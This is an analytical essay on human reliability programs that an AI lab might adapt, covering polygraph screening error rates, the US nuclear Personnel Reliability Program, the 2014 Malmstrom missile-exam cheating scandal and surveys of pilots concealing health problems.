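Some security officers have suggested polygraph tests for AI labs. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of the science for the US government, works through a similar example with 10,000 federal employees, 10 of them spies. The example assumes a polygraph more accurate than the evidence supports.

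If examiners set the threshold low enough to catch 80% of the spies, 1,606 people fail, and eight of them are spies. Raising it enough to spare nearly all of the loyal staff reduces the failures to 41, but only two of those are spies, and the other eight spies keep their jobs. No threshold avoids both kinds of error, because reducing one increases the other.

At the lower threshold, the imagined polygraph wrongly fails 16% of loyal people, compared with 5% for the lab's test. In the lab of 2,000, a 16% error rate would put about 320 loyal people under suspicion.

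Real screening is probably even less accurate. The council based its accuracy estimates on 57 studies of specific incidents, mostly mock crimes, in which the liar knows exactly what they are lying about. An examiner screening employees has to ask vaguer questions, such as whether they have ever revealed classified information to an unauthorized person. An honest researcher who once talked too freely at dinner might not know the right answer. Screening before employment is even harder, because the examiner has to infer future conduct from past conduct of a quite different kind.

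The council thought the polygraph could be useful because people who believe it works may confess, or may not apply for the job. But it found the test's accuracy "insufficient to justify reliance on its use in employee security screening". It said that if an agency used the test at all, a failed result should lead only to further investigation, never directly to action against the employee. Doctors also follow up on the results of an imperfect screening test, but they usually have a more accurate test to use next, and the council found no such test to follow the polygraph.

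It also warned that overconfidence in the polygraph may lead managers to relax other precautions, and that an agency may lose skilled people because it wrongly suspects them or because they fear a false result.

The US Department of Energy, whose nuclear laboratories prompted the review, later cut the number of employees subject to polygraph testing from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Testing a tenth as many people produces roughly a tenth as many false alarms, but a failed test is more likely to identify a spy only if spies are more common in the smaller group.

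### Checking on people again after they start

Assessing someone before they join is harder than checking each month how they are doing, because the assessor has to guess how they will be doing in a year, in conditions they have never experienced.

*Markers of Distress Among Behavioral and Physical Health Evacuees*, by Kim, Cifre and colleagues, reports data from both kinds of assessment for four people who had to leave Antarctica in an emergency. The four came from a nine-month study of 88 people at McMurdo, where planes can still land in winter. Seven of the 88 were evacuated, five for medical reasons and two for psychiatric ones, but three of the medical evacuees had completed only the first assessment.

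The first assessment measured how much people feared the symptoms of anxiety and how well they managed their emotions. Neither psychiatric evacuee stood out from the rest of the crew on either measure. But the monthly questionnaires showed that three of the four evacuees, including both psychiatric cases, became significantly more anxious than the rest of the crew at some point before they left.

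One psychiatric evacuee, whom the researchers call Sarah, was already more anxious and less cheerful than her crewmates in the second month. By the fourth month she was also restless and inattentive, with little appetite and an upset stomach. She left after the fifth month, so someone reading her answers would have had at least two months to offer help.

Four people is a very small sample, and the comparison isn't entirely fair to screening. The evacuees took the first assessment after 15 to 206 days at the station, so it could not show what assessors could have learned before departure. The study also worked backward from people who left, but a station doctor would need to know how many others were just as anxious and finished the winter without trouble. About four of the other 84 people would meet the usual statistical standard for an unusually high score in any given month.

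False alarms also add up when a lab repeats a test. If the lab of 2,000 gave its distress test every month, and the errors were independent, about 46% of the healthy staff would be flagged at least once in a year. The lab could remove most of these false alarms by waiting for two high scores in a row. But Frank, the other psychiatric evacuee, had only one unusually high anxiety score before he left the study after two months, so that rule would have missed him.

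Monthly checks may also miss acute episodes that start and end between assessments, according to the review *Psychological monitoring in isolated, confined, and extreme environments*. NASA gives astronauts on the space station a cognitive test every month and a private video call with a psychiatrist or psychologist every two weeks, usually for 15 to 20 minutes. A conversation also lets the clinician ask what a bad score means before anyone acts on it.

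Differences between the Mars-500 men appeared early and lasted, which suggests that the first few weeks may be especially informative. A lab that moves a team into stricter conditions could ask its members after two weeks how they are sleeping and coping, then adjust their workload or move anyone who wants to leave.

All of this depends on people answering honestly month after month, which is a lot to expect if admitting a problem can end their access to the work, as it can in US nuclear weapons units.

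## How nuclear personnel reliability programs work

Nobody in the US military may work with nuclear weapons until a commander certifies them as reliable, and the commander can remove them from that work at any time. The rules are in the Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024), a manual that combines the Pentagon's requirements for every service with the Air Force's own additions.

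The program divides jobs into two grades. People in critical positions either have access to a weapon and know enough to tamper with it undetected, or could help launch one. People in controlled positions, such as crane operators and armed guards, work close to weapons but lack that knowledge. Cooks and clerks in the same units don't need certification because they have no access.

### From selection to certification

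Suppose the Air Force chooses a lieutenant for a missile crew, which is a critical position. Before she starts, she goes through these checks:

1. Investigators examine her background for a Top Secret clearance. She fills in a security questionnaire, which she must update every five years, and the government keeps checking for new information about her in between.
2. Medical staff read all her available health and dental records. If the records are inadequate, a clinician evaluates her and consults a mental health specialist if there seems to be a reason to.
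3. Her new commander reads her personnel file in detail.
4. The commander interviews her in person, explains the standards and her duty to report problems, and judges whether she is suitable.
5. She takes a drug test within 30 working days of certification, before or after.

Some of the standards, such as technical proficiency, are easy to check. Others, such as "good social adjustment" and a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty, depend heavily on the commander's opinion.

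The screening doesn't include a standard psychological test. *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams, 1991) listed such a test among several recommendations the military had not adopted, and the 2024 manual still doesn't require one. Omitting the test may not weaken the program much, since early assessments poorly predicted who would struggle in Antarctica. The program relies more on watching people after they start.

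### Who sees what, and who decides

| Person | What they see | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| Competent medical authority, a specially trained clinician | Full health records | Which medical facts could affect reliability |
| Certifying official, usually the unit's commander | Personnel file, clearance results, reports from others, and relevant parts of the health records | Whether to certify or suspend someone, and whether to seek decertification |
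| Reviewing official, a more senior commander | The certifying official's case, and any further explanation they ask for | Whether to approve a decertification |
| Supervisors and colleagues | Everyday behavior | Nothing, but they must report concerns |
| Air Force headquarters | A written request with supporting evidence | Whether someone who lost certification can regain it |

The clinician therefore filters what the commander learns from the lieutenant's health records. If the lieutenant had confidentially reported a sexual assault, for example, the clinician could advise the commander to suspend her without revealing why. Clinicians can also describe a problem in general terms, but they must give the commander every relevant fact that could make the lieutenant less suitable for the work.

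Military clinicians can pass on this information without a service member's permission, but they need authorization from civilian employees and contractors. A lab that copied the program would deal only with civilians, so it would depend on their agreement more than the Air Force does.

### Continuous evaluation and suspension

Once she is certified, the lieutenant has to tell her supervisors about anything that might affect her work, including treatment by a civilian doctor or a therapist she sees online. She must also tell a clinic that she is in the program before it treats her. *AF improves its personnel reliability program* (Colón-Francia and Fortner, 2014) quotes a colonel whose rule of thumb was "when in doubt, report it". He gave a pending divorce as an example of something people in the program must report but other airmen might not have to.

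She and her colleagues have the same duty to report on one another. Failing to report may raise doubts about a person's own reliability. If she spends more than 60 days away with nobody able to evaluate her, her commander must have her records checked and interview her again before she returns to the work.

Suppose a doctor prescribes the lieutenant a sedating painkiller after an injury. If the medical authority thinks it could impair her decisions, her commander must hear about it before her next shift. The commander may then suspend her, which takes her off nuclear duty without starting to decertify her. A suspension lasts up to three months, and the commander can extend it three months at a time to a maximum of one year. She can return as soon as the problem no longer affects her reliability.

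The commander has less choice in some cases. Suspected suicidal behavior always leads to suspension until a mental health assessment is complete, and an alcohol-related incident leads to at least a suspension.

### Decertification and return

If the lieutenant no longer meets the standards, her commander starts to decertify her and must give her the reasons in writing within 15 working days. The reviewing official then has 15 working days to announce a decision. If the official agrees with the commander, the decertification goes on her permanent record; otherwise, the Air Force destroys the case file.

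Some conditions require decertification, including a revoked security clearance, involvement in drug dealing, and any past use of a drug that can cause flashbacks. A person must also be decertified if the commander loses confidence in their reliability, which gives the commander a great deal of power.

A mental health diagnosis doesn't require decertification. The commander can consider a specialist's recent opinion that a disorder is under control and unlikely to return, or evidence that the person was temporarily unstable after a death or the end of a marriage.

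Officially, decertification is not a punishment and cannot be the basis for disciplinary action. But it takes people away from the job they trained for, and they have limited means of contesting it. ClearanceJobs, a news site for people with security clearances, reported in 2025 that the Army and Navy let people submit a written rebuttal, while Air Force personnel can only ask a higher authority to reconsider. The Navy also lets its members and civilian staff appeal the reviewing official's decision.

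A decertified person can return if the original reason no longer applies. Someone with an alcohol use disorder must first complete intensive treatment and a year of aftercare, then get a favorable psychological evaluation. Headquarters makes the final decision, and the person goes through the full initial screening again.

### The two-person rule

The two-person rule limits what an unreliable person can do if no one has noticed the problem. It prevents anyone from working alone with a weapon or the means to launch one, and it requires each of the two people to know the task well enough to recognize an unauthorized act by the other. For the same reason, the Air Force doesn't pair two people who have only interim certification, which it can grant before a background investigation is finished.

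As Abrams described the launch procedure for land-based missiles in 1991, four officers in two separate control capsules each had to decide to launch, and any other capsule could send a command to stop the launch.

Pairing people helps because it is unlikely that both will be unreliable. Suppose 3% of certified people are unreliable. If the Air Force paired people at random, and their problems were unrelated, both would be unreliable in only 0.09% of pairs, or about one in 1,100. All four members would be unreliable in fewer than one in a million groups of four.

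People's problems are often related. Members of a crew may work the same exhausting schedule, trust the same faulty information or persuade each other to break a rule. Dumas (2001), in *Why Mistakes Happen Even When the Stakes Are High*, argues that groups can be less reliable than individuals. His example is the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship whose crew had been warned of a possible Iranian attack in July 1988. The crew saw an airliner climbing out of Iran, misread it as a fighter jet descending toward them, and shot it down with nearly 300 people aboard. Having more people on watch didn't prevent the mistake, because they all expected an attack.

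An AI lab could apply the two-person rule to actions such as copying model weights or changing the code that controls a training run. The rule would not protect a research method that someone can explain in a few sentences, so for secrets like that a lab has to rely much more on the judgment and goodwill of each person who knows them.

### How many people lose certification

Abrams obtained the Pentagon's annual figures for all the services from 1975 to 1990. These are some of them:

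| Year | Certified people | Decertified that year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 119,625 | 5,128 | 4.3% |
| 1978 | 116,253 | 5,797 | 5.0% |
| 1983 | 104,772 | 5,085 | 4.9% |
| 1986 | 97,693 | 2,531 | 2.6% |
| 1990 | 66,510 | 1,900 | 2.9% |

The services decertified about 66,000 people in those 16 years. Drug abuse accounted for 30% of the cases and alcohol for about 10%. Another 20% fell under a category for mental, physical or character traits that could make someone unreliable. The rest involved negligence, crime or a poor attitude.

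The rate fell sharply after 1983. Abrams found no evidence that commanders had become more lenient, and attributed most of the fall to drug testing and a "zero tolerance" policy that the military introduced in 1981.

The decertification rate was lower still in 2019, at least in part of the Air Force. Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, decertified 1.5% of its certified active-duty airmen that year, including 0.39% for mental health. Mental health therefore accounted for about 26% of its decertifications. In 1990, psychiatric and behavioral problems accounted for 27% of decertifications across all the services, or about 0.8% of everyone certified.

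On these figures, the risk of losing certification for such a problem roughly halved. But the 1990 category was broader than mental health, and the 2019 figures cover one command rather than every service. The Air Force also moved its security guards into a separate reliability program at some point, which makes the two groups harder to compare.

The 0.39% is also a share of everyone certified, not of those who sought care. An airman deciding whether to see a therapist wants to know what share of those who sought care lost certification, which could be much higher. Suppose everyone the command decertified for mental health had sought care. If 4% of certified airmen sought care that year, about one in ten of them lost certification; if 20% did, about one in fifty did. The published percentages don't show which is closer to the truth, and they leave out suspensions, which can take someone off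 the job for months.

### The 2015 rewrite and later changes

By the early 2010s, the program had become a burden on the people who ran it. In 2012 it covered more than 12,000 Air Force personnel and took commanders, administrators and medical staff at the bases nearly 38,000 hours, according to Colón-Francia and Fortner. That is only about three hours per certified person, or the work of roughly 19 full-time employees, but the total doesn't appear to include the time airmen spent on the program's procedures.

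Those procedures could be too cautious. Air Force Global Strike Command gave the example of an airman who could be automatically suspended for an off-base dental appointment. The command planned to reverse the default, so that commanders would treat the airman as fit for duty unless they had a reason not to.

The Air Force announced the overhaul in February 2014, during a cheating scandal in its missile force. It rewrote its manual to set one standard for the whole service, stopped lower levels from adding their own rules, and stressed that commanders were in charge. The Pentagon reissued its own manual in January 2015.

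Airmen at Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana saw the practical effects that October. *PRP changes streamline procedures* (Dickey, 2015) reported that people in the program no longer had to check in and out of a special clinic before each medical appointment. They also stopped wearing a badge in the medical building that identified them as program members, and stopped carrying paper records between offices. Dickey presented the changes as a way to encourage airmen to seek care. The changes made appointments quicker and less conspicuous, but airmen still had to identify themselves as program members each time, and their commanders could still learn about the results.

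Later changes moved some of the work away from the bases. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise*, a report by the US government's audit office, covers the role of the Administrative Qualification Cell, a central office that screens people before they leave for a nuclear assignment so that fewer arrive unable to do the job. Under the 2024 rules, it can also reject junior and mid-ranking candidates without consulting the commander they would have worked for. This probably makes decisions more consistent, although it is odd in a program that the Department of the Air Force still describes as the commander's.

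The 2024 edition also tells commanders not to remove people solely to avoid risk. Without such a rule, a cautious commander has a strong incentive to suspend anyone with a problem, because a bad decision to keep someone on duty is much easier to see than an unnecessary suspension.

### Civilian nuclear programs

The Energy Department, which builds and maintains the country's nuclear weapons, runs a similar system called the Human Reliability Program. It covers staff and contractors who work on weapons or have access to large amounts of material that could fuel one. It involves mental health specialists more than the military program does. A psychologist interviews each person before certification and every year afterwards, and people take a standard psychological test when they join and every three years from then on. Anyone who loses certification can ask for a hearing before an administrative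 judge, a much stronger right than airmen have.

Civilian nuclear power plants use lighter checks on far more people. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2008 fitness-for-duty rule required plants to test workers randomly for drugs and alcohol and to train them to notice and report signs that a colleague was impaired. Plants also had to provide an employee assistance program, whose counselors had to keep a worker's identity private unless the worker's condition posed an immediate hazard.

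The same rule barred operators, guards and others in jobs important to safety from working more than 16 hours in any 24, or more than 72 hours in any seven days, with limited exceptions. They could also declare themselves too tired to work. Some of the AI lab staff who spoke to the BBC would have been well over the weekly limit.

The limit on hours addresses exhaustion across a whole team, which military-style monitoring handles badly. If everyone is exhausted before a deadline, team members may not notice anything unusual about each other, and a commander who set the deadline may not want to hear about it. The limit doesn't depend on anyone admitting to a problem. It is also one of the easiest parts of these programs for an AI lab to copy, since it involves no medical records or reports on colleagues.

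### Whether reliability programs prevent incidents

The best-documented failures happened around a single submarine base at Bangor, in Washington State, where 1,024 people held certification. Four people who had been certified were involved in suicide or killings between January 1989 and January 1990, as Abrams recounts:

- An 18-year-old Marine shot himself while on duty in a guard tower.
- A technician who helped to control a submarine's missiles murdered an elderly couple.
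- A reserve officer who had earlier held a command at Bangor stabbed two people to death.
- Another missile technician shot two crewmates and a shop clerk dead and then killed himself, according to the official account, which a lawyer for his family disputed.

Recent reviews of their records had found no reason to revoke their certification. But people around two of them had seen warning signs. The Marine had talked for weeks about killing himself and punctured his arms with a needle. The second technician drank heavily, carried an unregistered gun and claimed to be a trained assassin. Nobody told their superiors. More thorough screening before entry might not have helped in either case, but a single report from a colleague could have.

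Abrams chose Bangor because so much had gone wrong there, so those 12 months don't show how often the program fails. They also don't show that weapons were in danger, since none of the four damaged a weapon or tried to launch one, though the two-person rule did not protect the people they killed.

The fact that nobody has ever launched an American nuclear weapon without authorization would be weak evidence that the program works even if there were no other safeguards. Abrams's figures add up to about 1.6 million person-years of certified service between 1975 and 1990. If one person in a million would cause an unauthorized launch in any given year without a reliability program, the country would have expected one or two launches over that period, with about a one-in-five chance of none. In reality, the two-person rule and electronic locks on many of the weapons also help explain why there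 have been no unauthorized launches.

Britain is the nearest thing to a comparison group. In 1991 it did no special screening of nuclear weapons staff beyond the normal checks for military service, and it has had no known unauthorized launch either. But Britain had far fewer weapons and published nothing about unreliable behavior among the people who handled them, so its record does not prove that screening is pointless.

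The number of decertifications is also a poor measure of success. It doesn't show how many unstable people the program missed, or how many of those it removed would have done any harm. The 1990 total counts everyone commanders removed that year, some of them for a poor attitude or a criminal conviction, so it doesn't support Abrams's inference that at least 1,900 unstable people were in the nuclear forces at any one time.

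The clearest evidence that monitoring changes behavior comes from drug testing. The share of service members who said they had used drugs in the past month fell from 27% in 1980 to about 14% in 1985, after the military expanded urine testing. These figures cover the whole armed forces, not only nuclear units, and stricter penalties may also have made people less willing to admit to drug use. Dumas adds that hallucinogen use may have risen, perhaps because the military had no cheap mass test for LSD. If so, some people switched to a drug that was harder to detect.

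Researchers could measure this effect because drug use was common. An AI lab could likewise test its own checks by counting frequent events, such as files sent to the wrong person or mistakes that a second reviewer caught, rather than thefts of model weights, which would be too rare to reveal much. It could introduce the checks in some teams a few months before others and compare the two groups.

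## Burnout and cheating in the US nuclear missile force

Counting everyday mistakes is useful only if people don't hide them. In January 2014 the Air Force announced that officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been sharing answers to exams on operating nuclear missiles. These officers had all passed the reliability checks for nuclear duty.

Missile launch officers, or missileers, are typically 22 to 27 years old. They work 24-hour shifts in underground launch centers, where each pair is responsible for ten missiles. No launch order has ever come, so a normal shift consists mostly of checklists and waiting.

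### RAND's burnout study

In November 2012, the general in charge of the land-based missiles asked for help with stress and misconduct in his force, and RAND had 90 days to investigate. The force's court-martial rate that year was more than twice that of the Air Force as a whole, according to CBS News' *Troubles with U.S. nuke program run deep*.

Hardison, Rhodes and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying Key Workplace Stressors Affecting Twentieth Air Force*, describe 30 discussion groups at the three missile bases, with 112 service members and 15 spouses. The service members also privately answered ten questions about how often they had feelings such as tiredness, hopelessness or being trapped. The scale ran from 1 for "never" to 7 for "always", and RAND treated an average of 4 or more as burnout. These are some of the results:

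| Group | People | Stress (1–7) | Burnout (1–7) | "I enjoy my job" (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch officers | 13 | 5.8 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| Chefs at missile sites | 5 | 5.5 | 4.4 | 1.8 |
| Junior security guards | 20 | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| Security lieutenants | 11 | 4.7 | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| Maintenance team chiefs | 8 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 4.1 |

Stress alone doesn't explain the burnout. The security lieutenants found their work as stressful as the junior guards did, but they enjoyed it and showed little burnout. Hardison and colleagues suggest that enjoying a job may protect people from burning out. The causation could also run the other way, since someone already burned out is unlikely to report enjoying the job.

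Twelve of the 13 launch officers wrote complaints about leadership or the organization's culture. Across the groups, people described micromanagement and a constant fear of making mistakes. One participant summed up the attitude to the work as "We just don't want to get in trouble."

The thirteen volunteers made up less than 3% of the launch officers, and RAND sent some invitations only a day in advance. An Air Force spokesman quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Missileer Burnout* called the study useful but wanted commanders to read it alongside larger surveys, one of which had more than 3,500 participants. His caution is fair, and Hardison also wanted a larger sample, but a larger survey would be better only if people answered it as frankly as they had spoken to RAND.

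In November 2013, when some officers at Malmstrom were probably still sharing exam answers, Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel told an audience at the nuclear command's headquarters that "perfection must be the standard for our nuclear forces." Hardison called expectations of perfection "unproductive and unrealistic".

### What investigators found at Malmstrom

Agents investigating illegal drugs found exam material on missileers' phones. At first, the Air Force knew of one officer who had shared answers with 16 others, and 17 more who admitted knowing about it. Air Force Global Strike Command reported that none of the 34 had told their leaders and that the Air Force decertified them all.

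By March 2014, the number implicated had grown to 100, about half of Malmstrom's roughly 200 missileers (Defense Department, 2014). Evidence from phones suggested the cheating went back to November 2011. Air Force investigators reviewed 88 cases, found wrongdoing in 79 and cleared nine officers. Criminal investigators kept nine other cases, eight of which involved mishandling classified information.

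Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired* breaks down the 79 by what they did. Sixty-seven received answers, and 28 of them also sent answers to others. Four only sent answers, three asked for answers but didn't get any, and five knew about the cheating but didn't report it.

The 79 faced punishments ranging from a letter of counseling to a court-martial. The Air Force also removed nine officers from leadership posts, nearly the whole chain of command above the missile crews, although none had taken part in the cheating. Colonel Robert Stanley, who commanded the base's missile wing, resigned. In October, he had praised his people for passing an inspection with "a perfect score", as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported at the time.

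Most missileers didn't need to cheat to pass. When the Air Force ordered the whole force to retake the exam in January, 95.6% of 472 officers passed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *ICBM Force Retakes Nuclear Proficiency Exam*. The pass rate was similar in earlier years, so commanders had seen no hint of a problem in it. The retest is weaker evidence about the officers first caught, who had already lost their certification and probably didn't take it.

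### How perfect scores became necessary

Missileers took three exams a month, each with about 30 questions, and needed 90% to pass. Commanders had little besides the scores by which to compare them. *Organizational Dysfunction in the US Air Force* (Fujii-Takamoto, 2016), a thesis by an Air Force officer that draws on the investigation report, points out that when a crew did everything right on a shift, nothing happened. Crews came to believe that commanders used the scores to decide who would get the better jobs, and that anything below 100% would count against them.

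One of those better jobs was instructor, which cut a missileer's underground shifts from eight a month to two, according to an independent review for the Department of Defense (2014). A score of 97% was a comfortable pass, but it could keep a missileer from getting such a job.

This was a harsh standard. Suppose an officer knows the answers to 98% of the questions that examiners might ask. She would pass a 30-question exam 99.7% of the time but get a perfect score only 55% of the time (0.98<sup>30</sup>). She would get three perfect scores in only about one month in six. An honest officer who knew the material very well would therefore usually look worse than a colleague who had seen the answers.

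Missileers also had no safe place to make mistakes, because training had become another form of testing. The investigators found that leaders and crews saw identifying their own errors as counterproductive. Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Systemic Problems*, said there was "no room for error ever" and that this was wrong for a training environment. An officer who admitted she didn't understand a procedure might get help, but she would also reveal a weakness to people who could affect her career.

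Sharing exam answers also looked a lot like the teamwork that the job required, so texting one to a friend may have seemed like a small step. The two people in a launch center are supposed to catch each other's mistakes, but they took the exams alone. Crew commanders felt pressure to help their less experienced deputies. Senior officers took the exams together to check that the questions were fair, but crews saw this as leaders helping each other. Some instructors at the initial training school led students to expect help with exams once they reached their bases.

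Few people had a reason to report the cheating. Most squadrons consisted of lieutenants and captains under one or two much more senior officers, and the junior officers were loyal mainly to each other. In the investigators' survey, 60.2% of respondents agreed at least somewhat that their squadron's leaders knew about improper behavior, and another 10.4% declined to answer, according to Observer-Reporter's *Air Force nuclear test cheating related to flawed leadership*. The investigators found no evidence that commanders knew about the specific cheating at Malmstrom, but people who think their leaders already know about cheating will see little point in reporting it.

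James said that things could have been very different if one person had spoken up. But by then most of the people who knew had also received answers, so reporting the cheating would have meant reporting themselves.

### Whether a few bad officers explain it

Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, who led Air Force Global Strike Command, traced the cheating to four officers, three of whom were also under investigation for drugs. He told reporters that it probably would never have happened without those four. His view has some support. About 120 of Malmstrom's missileers took the same exams under the same pressure, and investigators didn't establish that they had cheated or known about the cheating.

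Wilson also said that investigators had found no cheating at the other two missile bases, but this is weak evidence that the system all three shared was not to blame. Investigators held discussions at each base, and the Air Force asked every crew member whether they knew of any sharing of exam material that could disqualify someone from nuclear duty. Anyone who answered yes risked losing their own certification. Nobody searched phones at the other bases, because no evidence from Malmstrom led there. Jacobson (2014), in *ICBM Force Leaders Removed From Command in Cheating Scandal*, mentions other reports that cheating had been widespread for decades, and one missileer told investigators that squadron leaders were "just another generation of cheaters".

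Weak leadership is a better explanation, but it's incomplete. Fujii-Takamoto argues that the investigators blamed the commanders too much, because they had inherited a missile force that the Air Force had neglected since the end of the Cold War. Three-quarters of the accused were lieutenants, so they had probably learned the habit from people who were there before them. Firing commanders for failing to notice cheating may also have mixed effects, since it gives their successors reason both to look harder for problems and to hope nobody finds any.

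The Navy provides the best evidence that the system mattered. Sailors at a nuclear propulsion school in Charleston, South Carolina, also cheated on an exam, under different commanders and in a different job. They needed the qualification to become chief petty officers. Some had bought homes nearby, and they studied after 12-hour workdays. The independent reviewers found "remarkably common characteristics" in the two cases but insisted that pressure didn't excuse the cheating.

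Two scandals are not a fair sample, because the reviewers didn't look for units that stayed honest under the same pressures. Still, the most likely explanation is that a handful of officers at Malmstrom made test answers easy to get, and the scoring system gave dozens of others a strong reason to want them.

### Inspections, micromanagement and trust

Hagel ordered two wider reviews of the nuclear forces in February 2014. Madelyn Creedon, a Pentagon official, led the internal review with two military colleagues. Two retired commanders, General Larry Welch and Admiral John Harvey, led the independent one. Hagel wrote in his memo, *Nuclear Enterprise Review Corrective Action Implementation* (Department of Defense, 2014), that both review teams judged the nuclear deterrent safe, secure and effective.

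The independent reviewers were much less positive about how the forces achieved this. They described units in which "inspection is the mission". One person's mistake, combined with one inspector's judgment, could make a whole missile wing or submarine fail an inspection. A failure then led to more inspections and drills, leaving an already overworked unit less time to train.

Leaders responded to mistakes by adding rules, until nobody could follow all of them. The reviewers thought this made serious failure more likely, and wrote, "Micro-perfection generates macro-risk to the mission." Crews usually got the work done by giving up time with their families, so senior leaders looking at the results saw nothing wrong.

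The personnel reliability program was the reviewers' worst example. The Pentagon had already removed most of the excess paperwork from its rules, but the reviewers found no commander who had stopped doing it. Most commanders admitted they kept doing it to protect themselves from inspectors. The reviewers saw this as a sign of distrust in the people doing the work.

Their report relies on interviews and professional judgment and doesn't measure how common each problem was. Lowther, who served on one of the Air Force's own review teams, found in *A year later* (2015) that three Air Force studies had largely reached the same conclusions. That agreement makes the diagnosis more credible, though the studies examined the same force at about the same time, when the scandal was already well known.

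### What changed, and whether it worked

The Air Force kept the 90% pass mark but stopped recording scores, so exams became pass/fail. It planned to evaluate missileers as it evaluates pilots, with a 17-month cycle of open-book and closed-book exams, a simulator session and observation of a real shift. Crews in the field were to make more decisions without calling a senior officer for permission. A separate improvement program drew on nearly 2,000 surveys and 835 interviews and led to 350 approved recommendations.

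Pass-fail scoring is a sensible fix for the problem investigators found, because an officer who expects to pass with 96% gains nothing by cheating. It does much less to deter an officer who expects to fail with 88%.

There is little evidence on whether honesty or morale improved. PBS's *Air Force fires 2 nuclear missile corps commanders* reports that later in 2014 the Air Force fired senior officers at the other two missile bases on the same day. The firings suggest that the leadership problems went beyond Malmstrom, but they don't show whether crews had stopped cheating. RAND had recommended a regular survey, but no published results appear to repeat its burnout questions. The services tracked whether they had carried out the reviews' recommendations but were still working out how to measure whether the changes had helped.

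Favorable reports about the missile force would not prove that it was free of serious problems. An outside review called the force "thoroughly professional" in April 2013, according to PBS's *Cheating nuclear force rated thoroughly professional*. By then, the cheating had probably been going on for more than a year.

### When a lab's own numbers stop measuring

The comparison between a missile wing and an AI lab is limited, because AI researchers don't sit monthly exams, their work has visible results, and they can quit. But a lab could easily recreate the Malmstrom problem with a different metric. If any reported security mistake hurts the team leader's performance review, a team with no reported mistakes might be careful, or it might have stopped reporting them. The lab couldn't tell which, and the team that reported its mistakes most honestly would look the worst.

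An assessment that people cannot safely fail stops measuring what it was meant to. A lab can refer ordinary mistakes to a trainer who has no say in promotions, and judge managers partly on whether they fix the causes of those mistakes. It can do this without dropping its standards or forgiving someone who deliberately leaks a secret.

The lab can also check its numbers without relying on people to confess, by planting harmless faults in its test scripts. If it plants 20 over a year and staff report 12, a low count of reported faults doesn't mean there are few faults. The lab would still need to find out whether people missed the other eight or noticed them and kept quiet.

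## Why people hide problems, and how many do

The missileers at Malmstrom who knew about the cheating had little to gain by reporting it and would have risked their careers. Pilots, soldiers and astronauts face a similar choice when they can't sleep, feel depressed or start taking a new medicine. Some choose concealment, which means withholding or misstating a problem the organization wants to know about.

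### What a person weighs before asking for help

A simple inequality describes the choice. A person asks for help if

*V* > *pL* + *S*

Here *V* is what the help is worth to them, *p* is how likely they think they are to lose the job for asking, and *L* is how bad that loss would be. *S* is the harm they expect from stigma, whether or not they keep the job.

Suppose an engineer has slept badly for months and feels low. Getting help would benefit her by 20 points, losing her job would harm her by 100, and the embarrassment of asking would harm her by 5. If she thinks asking carries a 7% chance of losing her job, the expected harm is 7 + 5 = 12 points, so she asks. If she thinks the chance is 50%, the expected harm is 55 and she says nothing. She stays silent whenever she puts the chance above 15%, because the expected harm is then greater than the benefit.

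The 7% comes from naval aviation. Chee and De Cecchis (2017), in *Sensitive Employment Evaluations*, found that over 93% of aviation personnel who received mental health care also received a medical recommendation to return to flying. They reported a 98% approval rate for civilian aviators. Both figures are shares of the people who sought care, unlike the published decertification rates for nuclear units.

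The risk could still be higher than 7% for some pilots, such as those with severe depression, because those who came forward may have had milder problems or good reason to expect approval. Even a pilot who is recommended for return can lose a promotion or a good assignment after months on the ground.

Accurate odds won't persuade everyone to ask for help, either. If the engineer rates the harm of losing her job at 300 rather than 100, even a 7% chance of losing it brings the expected harm of asking for help to 26, and she hides the problem even though she knows the odds. A pilot who loses a medical certificate can't fly for any airline, whereas an AI researcher who loses access at one lab may soon find work at another. But a researcher who believes the team's work could prevent a catastrophe, or who needs the job to stay in the country, may have as much to lose as the pilot.

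The inequality assumes that people are more calculating than they are and that they know they have a problem. *Barriers and Facilitators to Mental Health Support Among Airline Pilots*, a review, reports that pilots tend to be overconfident about their own mental health and much less confident about their colleagues'. A pilot who thinks he is fine sees almost no value in help, so he won't ask for it however safe asking becomes.

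### How many pilots avoid care

Pilots are a useful group to study because they need regular medical approval to work. *Multinational comparison study of aircraft pilot healthcare avoidance behaviour* describes the largest survey, an online one in which 56% of 3,765 American civilian pilots reported having avoided health care because they feared losing their flying status. *Embracing the Principles of Preventative Medicine* (2023), an article from the airline pilots' union ALPA, adds that 26.8% had misrepresented or withheld information for similar reasons.

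The 56% may overstate how many pilots currently hide mental health problems. The sample wasn't random, and pilots with a grievance about medical rules had more reason to take part. The question also covered past behavior and physical problems, so a pilot who once put off seeing a doctor about a sore knee could count alongside one who has hidden depression for years.

Another survey asked 264 American military pilots similar questions. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that 72% had avoided care, and 33.7% had flown with a new symptom they thought a doctor should probably look at. About 15% of the civilians had done the same. *Self-Reported Health Care Avoidance Behavior in U.S. Military Pilots* adds that 55.5% had sought informal medical care, which means many pilots were getting advice without an official record.

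Among the civilians, 66% of those who flew for pay had avoided care, compared with 44% of those who didn't. This fits the inequality, because people who fly for a living have more to lose. But paid pilots may also face stricter examinations or have flown for longer, which would give them more occasions to avoid a doctor. The military survey was small, and nobody could verify its anonymous answers.

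A survey of French airline pilots provides better evidence about mental health. Percheron, Prouvost-Keller and colleagues (2025), in *Mental health of airline pilots in France*, sent an anonymous questionnaire to every member of the main French pilots' union and analyzed 1,220 replies. Of these pilots, 28.3% said they did not disclose psychological symptoms to the examiner who renews their medical certificate, because they feared losing it.

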